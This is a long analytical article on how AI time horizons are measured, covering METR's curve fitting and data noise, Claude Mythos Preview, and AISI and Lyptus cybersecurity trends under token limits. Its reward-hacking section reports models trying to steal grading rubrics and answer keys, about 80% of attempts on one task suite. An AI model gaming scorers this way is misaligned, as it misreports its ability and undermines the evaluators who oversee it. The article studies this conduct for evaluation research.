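METR's standard curve treats every doubling of task length as the same increase in difficulty. In its January note, METR had already said that a more flexible curve would be better, and that it had kept the simple one partly so that people could understand the method. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible version to the results of 26 AI models:

log-odds of success = a − b × f(log₂ t)

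Here a is the ability of the AI model, b is a steepness that all the models share, and f converts the human time t into difficulty for AI. METR's formula is the special case in which f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let f curve to fit the results, as long as it never decreased. Barry had also tried flexible curves, but fitted a separate one to each model. Nguyen and Fithian think this is why Barry's curves did not predict better than the simple formula.

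A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which b × f equals a. In the flat range between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability raises the horizon a lot. Suppose each doubling of task length normally adds one unit of difficulty, but only a quarter of a unit in the flat range. If the best models gain one unit of ability every six months, their horizon doubles every six months outside the range and every month and a half inside it. Doubling times could therefore shorten for a while even if ability was rising steadily.

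METR's published trend largely avoids this distortion because METR fits a straight line to tasks that range from about a second to 30 hours, and one flat stretch in the middle barely changes that line. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability in place of horizons and rescaled them, the result almost matched METR's chart, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). The chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability, and its steady rise does not depend on the flat stretch. But the horizons it gives in minutes are less accurate for models such as GPT-4. For six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the flexible fit changes the horizons substantially, in some cases to values outside METR's 95% intervals.

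This makes the doubling times since 2023 less certain, because the early part of that trend relies on models in the affected range. If GPT-4's true horizon were half the published one, there would be 7.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 instead of 6.5, and if it were twice the published one, there would be 5.5. Estimates for the strongest models hardly change under the new fit. Nguyen and Fithian add that longer tasks may not follow the same straight line, since difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply beyond 30 hours.

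They also found that repeated attempts give less information than METR's method implies. If attempts at the same task were independent, a model would pass all or fail all of its attempts on about 60% of tasks, but it actually does so on 83%. Evaluators therefore learn much less from running a model eight times on one task than from running it once on each of eight tasks.

### Errors in level and errors in slope

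Errors in the human times can shift the whole trend up or down, or change its slope. Suppose METR records the time for a task as c × tᵏ, where t is the true time. The constant c cancels out of the doubling time. The exponent k multiplies the number of doublings between any two models, so the measured doubling time is the true one divided by k. If METR timed five-minute tasks correctly but recorded ten-hour tasks as taking 20 hours, k would be about 1.14, and a true doubling time of 5 months would be measured as 4.4 months.

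ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis found mostly errors that shift the horizons up or down rather than change how fast they grow. The systematic error shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, it would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months but leave the doubling time the same. Counting the contractors' failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Even if the smaller increase applied to the oldest model and the larger one to the newest, this would add only a fifth of a doubling to the entire trend.

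Researchers can agree on how fast task length is doubling while disagreeing widely on how long a task models can do. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. He estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1, which matches METR's 131 days. But for the newest model in the data, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, while Moss estimated about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and about 5 minutes for a task picked at random. The figure for a random task is much lower because unusually hard tasks can reduce an 80% success rate by far more than 20 points, while unusually easy ones can raise it by 20 at most.

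Moss first argued that METR's figure described tasks of average difficulty and so overstated what models could do about tenfold. METR staff replied that their figure was closer to the one for a random task, and Moss withdrew that description of METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. That model estimated the spread in difficulty using only tasks that METR had timed people doing, which avoids the extra noise from tasks with estimated times. The dispute leaves 80% horizons very uncertain, but Moss points out that the effect on the trend is "just a level-shift".

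Noise in the human times is more likely to change the slope of the trend line. Barry estimates that 80% of individual contractors' times fall within a factor of about 3 of the true time, and 80% of METR's own estimates within a factor of 4. When measurements are this noisy, the highest values tend to be too high, so METR has probably overstated the length of many of its longest tasks. That would inflate the horizons of the best recent models but barely change those of older models.

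Barry tested this in two ways. Treating every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Barry also added increasing amounts of artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons responded, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons without noise. This cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, but had no substantial effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5. A cut of that size would lengthen the doubling time from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 by about 9%. Barry puts little weight on the exact number and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

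METR may also have introduced a bias in the opposite direction by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people. They would have finished sooner, making those tasks look too short, and METR would have underestimated recent models' horizons and how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. METR says that its contractors on software tasks had more experience than those on machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, but this does not show whether skill rose with task length.

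Changing the definition of the horizon can affect the measured doubling time much more than any of these errors. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% threshold with the success rate of METR's contractors, so a model's horizon becomes the longest task on which it is at least as reliable as they were. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The contractors failed more often on longer tasks, so as models improve and take on longer tasks, they need a lower success rate to match the contractors. METR's pay scheme encouraged many of those failures, so the 1.9-month figure is a poor guide to the pace of progress.

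A token limit that reduced every model's horizon by the same factor would understate the horizons but leave the doubling time unchanged, while one that stopped only the newest models on the longest tasks would also make growth look slower than it was. Before publishing a model's horizon, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. Barry, Moss, ErnestScribbler, and Nguyen and Fithian all used runs that METR had already completed, so only new runs with larger budgets could reveal an error caused by token limits.

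## Claude Mythos Preview and the search for longer tasks

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than any earlier model to the limit of what METR's task suite can measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, after the correction to METR's curve fitting. The 95% interval runs from about 5 hours to about 66. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower limit, while the upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, because the suite has many tasks of around 5 hours and none of more than 30.

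### From twelve hours to at least sixteen

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra looked at the suite's 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably, and never solved the other five. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at the same pace. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, and ported a large game, each of which would take one person weeks or months. These projects suggest that a 12-hour horizon understates what agents can do when the goal is completely clear, but they don't establish a horizon of weeks, because their specifications were unusually precise and the results were imperfect.

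Other evidence suggests that 12 hours was too high. Either leaving out the public tasks or correcting for noise in the human times lowered the estimate to between 7 and 8 hours. When Alexander Barry made both changes, the estimate fell to 5 hours 20 minutes, and three other ways of fitting the curve gave between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. Barry warns against relying on these numbers because the noise correction is very uncertain. They are just inside METR's published interval.

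On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its chart. METR estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That day it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Five weeks earlier, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

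We can infer little about the pace of progress from a result of "16 hours or more". Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months after Opus 4.6. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 16 and a half hours over those two months. The result is therefore consistent with a model exactly on trend or one far above it.

The upper limits are even less informative. The limit is 55 hours for Mythos Preview and 66 for Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview has the longer estimated horizon. Both limits are about twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so they depend on how METR's formula extends the curve beyond the measured results.

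By August, METR had added no further models to its results page, which listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a horizon. METR attributes such gaps to its limited capacity, and says it publishes a horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in.

### Why there is no upper limit without failures

To see how the estimate behaves near the end of a suite, suppose the longest tasks are ten unrelated ones that take people 16 hours each, and the model attempts each once. If the steepness b is 0.6, these ten results alone give the following horizons.

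| Successes out of ten | Best-fitting 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 26 hours |
| 7 | 43 hours |
| 8 | 79 hours |
| 9 | about 200 hours |
| 10 | no finite value |

Ten successes in ten tasks give no finite best estimate of the model's horizon, because a longer horizon always makes that result more probable. A model with a 64-hour horizon would pass all ten tasks about 7% of the time, compared with 42% for a 256-hour horizon and 76% for a 1,024-hour horizon. The results do set a lower limit, since a model with a horizon under 54 hours would pass all ten less than 5% of the time.

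Now suppose the model passed eight of the tasks and ran out of tokens on the other two. With a larger token budget it finishes both, and the estimate goes from 79 hours to no finite value. The new result shows that the model is better than its first score suggested, but measuring how much better would require longer tasks.

METR's own fit uses tasks of every length, which helps to determine b. But small differences in b change the estimated horizon a lot when it lies beyond the longest task. With seven successes out of ten, the horizon is 33 hours if b is 0.8 and 69 hours if b is 0.4. Barry writes that without tasks over 30 hours, the right-hand end of the curve is "not meaningfully constrained".

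A few failures on very short tasks could add three hours to Opus 4.6's horizon because there were too few results on long tasks to correct the slope. When Barry changed the same kind of failure to successes for other models, none of their 50% horizons fell substantially, probably because those horizons were further below the longest tasks in the suite.

Barry also tried local regression, which follows the results at nearby task lengths instead of assuming one formula for the whole curve. When Barry added noise to the task lengths, the curve for Opus 4.6 sometimes never fell to 50%, so the method gave no horizon. METR's standard formula still produced one, but only by extending the curve to lengths where there were no tasks.

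### The cost of longer tasks

METR knew about the shortage before Mythos Preview. In January, when it doubled the number of tasks over eight hours, METR wrote that the suite still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a research note on simulating work with models that can do 200-hour tasks, which are more than six times as long as any in the suite.

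The doubling time in METR's November update is 3.6 months. At that rate, making the longest tasks in a suite ten times as long keeps the suite useful for only about one more year.

Timing people on such tasks would be very expensive. A task that takes 160 hours is four weeks of full-time work. If half the people fail, as happened on many of METR's longer tasks, getting three usable times takes about six attempts. If those who fail also work the full four weeks, that is 960 paid hours for one task, and twenty such tasks would take about ten years of paid work.

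Estimates are much cheaper than timing people, but less accurate. According to Barry, the average of three people's times is typically within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length (one standard deviation), while an expert's estimate without any timing is typically within a factor of about 2.9. Barry could check estimates only for tasks that people had also completed under timed conditions. These included few of the longest tasks, so nobody knows whether estimates are as accurate for tasks of 100 hours or more.

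### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from TH2, METR's new set of much longer tasks. The update also added more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. On automatically scored tasks, the horizon was still growing exponentially, doubling every 3.6 months.

At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to nearly 70 hours by November, which the old suite could not have measured.

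The doubling time now depends more on the estimated lengths of the longest tasks. If METR's estimates were double the true lengths for the new tasks but correct for the old ones, one of the 2.5 doublings measured over nine months would not be real, and the true doubling time would be six months. Over the 44 months since GPT-4, the same error would lengthen the doubling time only from 3.6 months to 3.9.

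Even with accurate human times, we would not know how hard the new tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. In October, they recommended that evaluators publish diagnostic plots with their horizons, especially when they add longer tasks to a suite. These plots can show whether difficulty for models keeps rising with human time or levels off again above 30 hours, which would make horizons jump. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and an appendix on time horizon diagnostics.

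The growing difficulty of measurement has also changed how METR assesses new models before release. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, those with results that are easy to check. METR based this mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in a researcher interview. NanoGPT speedruns are contests to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. One strong result can show that a new model is better than the last, but it can't show how long a task, in hours, either model can complete. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text.

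### Tasks that need judgment

Kinniment and colleagues also tested work that a program cannot easily score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers judged the designs. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which is hard to reconcile with a borderline pass. METR's own wording is probably more reliable. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

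These results can't be plotted on the time horizon chart because a time horizon requires a clear pass or fail on many tasks of different lengths, and METR's staff were grading the quality of a design. The results show improvement over the year, but not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's co-authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

The gap probably exists partly because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be scored automatically. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work.

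AI companies' records of their own research show a similar gap. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on assignments from its employees than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026) tried to measure the difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. No direct METR measurement was available, so Naam used horizons calculated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fell to 33 and 41 when Naam compared the same models on both sides.

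Naam concludes that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and badly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam is probably right that they overstate it, but the size of the gap is doubtful because one side of the comparison is an extrapolation. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours usually goes with a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, far beyond anything METR had measured on its old suite.

Naam also considers the objection that some real assignments may be impossible. If 15% of them were, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. With b at 0.6, this would make the measured 80% horizon about five times shorter. That could explain part of the gap, but the full gap is a factor of 33 or 41. Unclear goals and slow feedback remain a plausible cause of much of the rest.

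### Reward hacking on long tasks

Models can also exploit automatic scoring through reward hacking, such as finding the answer key or tampering with the test. METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide which scores to change.

Models can try to cheat very often on particular tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, quotes a METR report covering February and March. METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks. The model tried elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric from the testing software.

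The 80% figure counts attempts to cheat, so the share of passes that came from cheating may have been much lower. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic documented 18 runs in which Opus 4.6 tried to recover the answer key, and only two succeeded.

A hack that reviewers miss counts as a success and makes the horizon too long. In the example with ten 16-hour tasks, a model that solves six without hacking has a horizon of 26 hours, but two unnoticed hacks would roughly triple it, to 79 hours. Counting hacks as failures can make the horizon too short. If reviewers catch both hacks, the horizon stays at 26 hours, even if the model could have solved those two tasks without hacking.

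Missed hacks distort the doubling time mainly if newer models hack more often or hide it better, which makes growth look faster than it is. Larger token budgets could make this worse by giving a model more time to find a weakness in the scoring. A higher score with more tokens is good evidence of ability only if someone has checked how the model got it.

### METR's scaffolds and commercial coding agents

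Critics often complain that METR's scaffolds are weaker than commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If they are right, METR's time horizons are shorter than what models can achieve in the tools people use.

METR's published procedure addresses part of this complaint. Before a full evaluation, METR tries the model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The options include Claude Code, Codex and simpler scaffolds such as ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. METR can therefore use a commercial agent if it does better in the trial. A small trial could still miss an advantage that appears only on very long tasks, where the scaffold has to keep track of much more work.

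METR's move from its Vivaria software to AISI's Inspect gives some idea of how much the setup matters. On the original tasks, METR got these horizons from the two systems:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

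METR considers the significant differences for GPT-4o and o3 reasonable evidence that those two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including prompt wording. The horizons differed by about a quarter of a doubling for o3, or one month of progress at the November rate, and by about two months of progress for GPT-4o. These differences are small relative to the uncertainty in the horizons of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but the comparison included no commercial coding agents, and its longest tasks took people hours rather than weeks.

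## Cybersecurity doubling times measured with small token budgets

METR tries to make sure a model has enough tokens before publishing its time horizon, but the two main studies of task length in cybersecurity limited every model to a small fixed budget. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt and found that task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, allowed 2 million and found that it had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Both figures are fairly close to METR's doubling time for software, which AISI puts at 4.2 months since late 2024. But in both studies, a strong model solved more tasks when it had more tokens.

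### AISI's narrow suite

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports horizons for what AISI calls its narrow suite. Each task tests particular skills in a self-contained setup. The model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, for instance by attacking a website or working out how a program works without its source code. The longest takes an expert 12 hours. These tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs. AISI also tests longer attacks on simulated company networks, but it had only two of those at the time, too few to fit a horizon.

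AISI focuses on the 80% horizon. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. On METR's tasks, 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as 80% horizons. If that ratio also holds in cybersecurity, Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of between one hour and just over an hour and a half.

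### From eight months to 4.7

In November 2025, AISI estimated that task length was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published the following month, shows the 50% horizon rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI calls eight months "an estimated upper bound" on the doubling time, so progress may have been faster.

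AISI doesn't explain the label beside the chart, but in an appendix to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* it mentions a bias in that direction. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date. Suppose a model could do 5-minute tasks when it came out in early 2023 and 7-minute tasks after an update, and the best model 30 months later could do 75-minute tasks. The true doubling time, from 5 minutes to 75, would be 7.7 months, but AISI would have measured from 7 minutes to 75 and gotten 8.8 months.

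According to the appendix, AISI also gives models less computing than they could use. This would bias the doubling time in the same direction if the limit hurts newer models more.

By February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time for the 80% horizon had fallen to 4.7 months. AISI describes this as an acceleration, and it probably is one, but the pace rose less between November and February than the near doubling implied by the two estimates. The new estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, whereas the chart in the *Trends Report* goes back to early 2023. METR's doubling time also shortens when the trend line starts later, even with the same test results. The *Trends Report* also used experts' estimates of how long tasks take people, while AISI's later post uses real timings for over a third of the tasks.

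To see whether one unusual model was responsible for the result, AISI refitted the curve leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. That is reassuring for a trend with so few models, but every fit uses the same tasks and the same human times, so the range isn't a confidence interval.

AISI considers the long tasks a particular weakness. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. A larger sample might include long tasks that are much easier or much harder for models.

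### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did far better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 8 hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at AISI's February rate. Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5. But six tasks are too few to establish that Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is longer than 8 hours. A model that could do 80% of all such tasks would pass six unrelated tasks about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ = 0.26), and a model that could do 61% of them would pass all six about one time in twenty. Repeating each task doesn't help much, because a model that solves a task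 once usually solves it again.

AISI says its tasks are too short to show how sharply the two models' reliability would drop on tasks longer than 12 hours, so the upper ends of its intervals are high. It also says it can't yet tell whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster trend.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index that mostly covers the ability to build exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. This independently supports AISI's finding that both models were above the trend. Seven months is about one and a half doublings at AISI's February rate, which suggests a smaller jump than the comparison with Sonnet 4.5 implies. The conversion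 is approximate because the index does not measure task length.

Plotting progress by release date can also hide some of it. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which did better on its cyber tests. In a trend based on release dates, such an improvement appears to have been there from the start.

### Why AISI keeps the cap

Evaluators limit tokens to keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI points out in its work on token budgets that this assumes a larger budget would hardly change the result. This was roughly true for a long time, because many models soon stopped making progress when they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. The assumption seems to have become less accurate in cybersecurity since November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times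 larger than usual.

AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token limit for its time horizons anyway, partly because a fixed budget allows comparisons over time. If AISI gave only the newest models more tokens, nobody could tell how much of the rise in task length came from better models and how much from the larger budget. Retesting all the older models would solve this, but it would be expensive, and companies withdraw models from service.

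The other reason, according to AISI, is that success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon. On its longest tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 failed only because of the token limit.

AISI's token limit makes the horizon harder to interpret. Suppose two models can both finish a ten-hour task, one with 2 million tokens and the other with 3 million. Under AISI's limit, the first passes and the second fails, so the first gets a longer horizon. With 5 million tokens, both would pass. The capped horizon therefore depends on the budget, and it measures how efficiently a model uses tokens as well as how difficult a task it can do.

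The limit also affects long tasks most. A budget of 2.5 million tokens amounts to 15 million per hour of human time on a task that takes an expert ten minutes, but only about 208,000 per hour on the 12-hour task. A fixed limit is therefore likely to make the success curve steeper, and it reduces the measured performance of models that are good enough to attempt the longest tasks more than that of weaker models.

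A token cap could make the measured doubling time either too short or too long. If new models needed fewer tokens for the same work, the capped horizon would grow even if the hardest task models could finish stayed the same. But if new models gain more than old ones from extra tokens, the capped trend understates how fast their full abilities are growing. AISI's evidence favours the second possibility. It reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits, and that performance on its simulated networks would probably still improve beyond 100 million tokens. The doubling time for what models can do with ample tokens is therefore probably shorter than 4.7 months.

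The scaffold affects how much a model can do with its budget, and AISI deliberately uses a simple one. For the *Trends Report*, AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and structure of a cyber agent built on one leading model. These changes raised the agent's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points at 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. Two laboratories could therefore measure quite different horizons for the same model with the same token limit.

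A fixed limit is still useful for ranking models, and AISI was still using it in July 2026 to compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the frontier. One open-weight model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on AISI's narrow tasks, but only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the longer simulated attacks. AISI estimates that the model is 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. A comparison using only short tasks and small budgets would have missed the longer lag on the simulated attacks.

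AISI now tests frontier models on harder simulated networks, and two OpenAI models have already solved the hardest one, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

### Lyptus Research's 291 tasks

Lyptus's 2026 study, *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*, used METR's method. It covered 291 tasks and drew on seven existing benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks test short command-line operations, while others involve flaws in real software. Ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the estimates of human time. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) lists the benchmarks and models.

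The fifteen models on Clark's list run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. The last two had 50% horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours.

| Estimate | Trend starts | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | early 2023 | 50% and 80% | about 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
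| Lyptus, long-run | 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, recent | 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

AISI's February figure and Lyptus's recent one are closer than they look, because Lyptus's trend starts earlier in 2024 and so includes several months before reasoning models appeared. The two groups used different tasks, experts and success rates, yet both found that task length was doubling about every five months. Their agreement is good evidence that neither result depends on an unusual choice of tasks, but it can't rule out an error caused by small token budgets, because both groups used them.

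The long-run figure of 9.8 months is less certain. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives GPT-2 a horizon of 30 seconds. Growth from 30 seconds to 3.1 hours is about 8.5 doublings in seven years, or one every 9.8 months. On METR's software tasks, GPT-2's horizon was only 2 seconds. If it had also been 2 seconds on Lyptus's tasks, the doubling time would have been 6.8 months. GPT-2 may have been better at the shortest cyber tasks than at METR's, but the horizon of a model that can do almost nothing is hard to measure, and an error there affects the whole trend line. Clark's list also has no models from 2023, so there is little data to show when growth sped up.

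The two newest frontier models are above both of Lyptus's trend lines. As with Mythos Preview at AISI, this could mean that growth was still speeding up or that one group of releases was unusually strong.

Measured horizons can vary widely between studies. Sean Peters's earlier paper, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks. Peters recalled in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that the doubling time was about 5 months and that the best models of the time had a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes. AISI's figure for mid-2025 was over an hour, more than ten times as long.

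Peters gave the models one attempt at each task. Peters later conceded that the human times used to anchor the other estimates may be an important reason the horizons were so much lower than METR's for software. A uniform error in those times would not change the doubling time, and Peters's estimate of 5 months is close to the later estimates from AISI and Lyptus.

### Five times the tokens for GPT-5.3 Codex

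When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's token budget from 2 million to 10 million, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.8 doublings, which would take about ten months at the recent rate Lyptus measured. The Decoder reports that the researchers saw this as a sign they were still underestimating the rate of progress.

The extra tokens may not account for the whole increase. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short online summary of the study, reports that Lyptus re-ran the model's failures at 10 million tokens, but does not specify whether each run continued from where it had stopped or started over. Continuing a run measures what the extra tokens add, while starting over also gives the model a second chance, which could raise its score even with the same budget.

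The second attempt could account for most of the increase in the horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Suppose the larger budget made no difference and the two attempts were independent. A model that solves a task 29% of the time would then solve it at least once in two attempts 50% of the time. With METR's typical steepness of b = 0.6, success falls to 29% at a task length 2.8 times the 50% horizon. The second attempt alone would therefore raise the horizon from 3.1 hours to about 8.6.

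The real effect of a second attempt was probably much smaller, because models in METR's data usually either passed or failed every attempt at a task. If that were true of every task, a second attempt with the same budget would add nothing. The curve for Lyptus's tasks may also be steeper or shallower than METR's.

Researchers can continue a failed run with a larger budget only if it used up its 2 million tokens. If the model gave up or submitted a wrong answer before then, they have to restart the task to include it in a rerun. Rerunning only the failures also keeps every lucky success from the first round, some of which would become failures if researchers repeated the whole test.

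Rerunning the failed tasks with the original 2 million tokens would separate the two effects. Any successes in that rerun would show the benefit of a second attempt, and any additional ones at 10 million tokens would show the benefit of the larger budget.

Even if the extra tokens caused the whole increase, a result for one model is not enough to establish a faster doubling time. Lyptus's recent trend implies about four doublings in the 23 months between Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) and GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026). If older models had already plateaued by 2 million tokens, the larger budget would add 1.8 doublings at the recent end only, and the doubling time would fall from 5.7 months to about 4. If every model gained as much as GPT-5.3 Codex did, all the horizons would be 3.4 times as long, and the doubling time would still be 5.7 months. AISI observed that older models usually plateaued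 early, which makes a figure nearer to 4 months more likely, but confirming it would require running the older models with 10 million tokens as well.

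## The same cybersecurity tasks with twenty times the tokens

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, gives horizons for several generations of models on AISI's own narrow suite at two budgets, the usual 2.5 million tokens per task and 50 million. This is a larger increase in tokens than Lyptus had used.

| 80% horizon | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
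| Best models at the time | about 2 hours | about 14 hours | 7 times |
| One recent frontier model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours | 6 times |

A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings. At AISI's February rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, models would have needed about 13 months to improve that much on the small budget.

Measured progress was also faster with the larger budget. For frontier models released over the previous year, the trend line was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI concludes that the doubling time depends partly on the token budget.

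### The doubling times in days

The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a doubling time of 67 to 91 days (2.2 to 3.0 months) with the small budget and 40 to 50 days (1.3 to 1.6 months) with the large one. These ranges roughly match AISI's figure of a 60% steeper line, which would divide the doubling time by 1.6 and shorten 67 to 91 days to 42 to 57. The midpoints of the reported ranges, 79 and 45 days, imply a line about 75% steeper.

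Both ranges are far below 4.7 months (143 days). The 67 to 91 days come from the same 2.5-million-token budget as the 143 days, so the threefold speed-up from 143 days to 45 should not all be credited to the larger budget.

Those two figures differ because they are based on different models. AISI's February trend line started in late 2024 and ended before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The July line covers only the past year, and The Decoder names GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 among the models in AISI's graph. GPT-5.5 was well above the February trend, so a short line ending with similarly strong models is much steeper. Using the midpoints, the change of models shortens the doubling time by a factor of about 1.8, and the larger budget shortens it by about the same factor again.

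AISI's earlier results support the small-budget range. Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. An increase from 16 minutes to 2 hours is 2.9 doublings, so if it took seven or eight months, the horizon doubled every 73 to 84 days.

If the latest models reflect a one-off jump, both July doubling times are shorter than the long-term doubling time. The comparison between the two token budgets is still informative because it uses the same models for both.

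### How runs that hit the limit enter the fit

AISI estimated the horizons with a "penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates". McFadyen and colleagues, who used AISI's cyber data, explain how to calculate such rates. They record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. For any given budget, they count a run as a success if it first succeeded within that budget and as a failure otherwise.

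Suppose a model attempts a task five times. Four runs succeed, after 0.8, 2.1, 6 and 31 million tokens, and the fifth hasn't succeeded by 50 million. The success rate is 40% at 2.5 million tokens, 60% at 10 million and 80% at 50 million. The evaluator calculates these rates for every task, then fits a separate curve for each budget.

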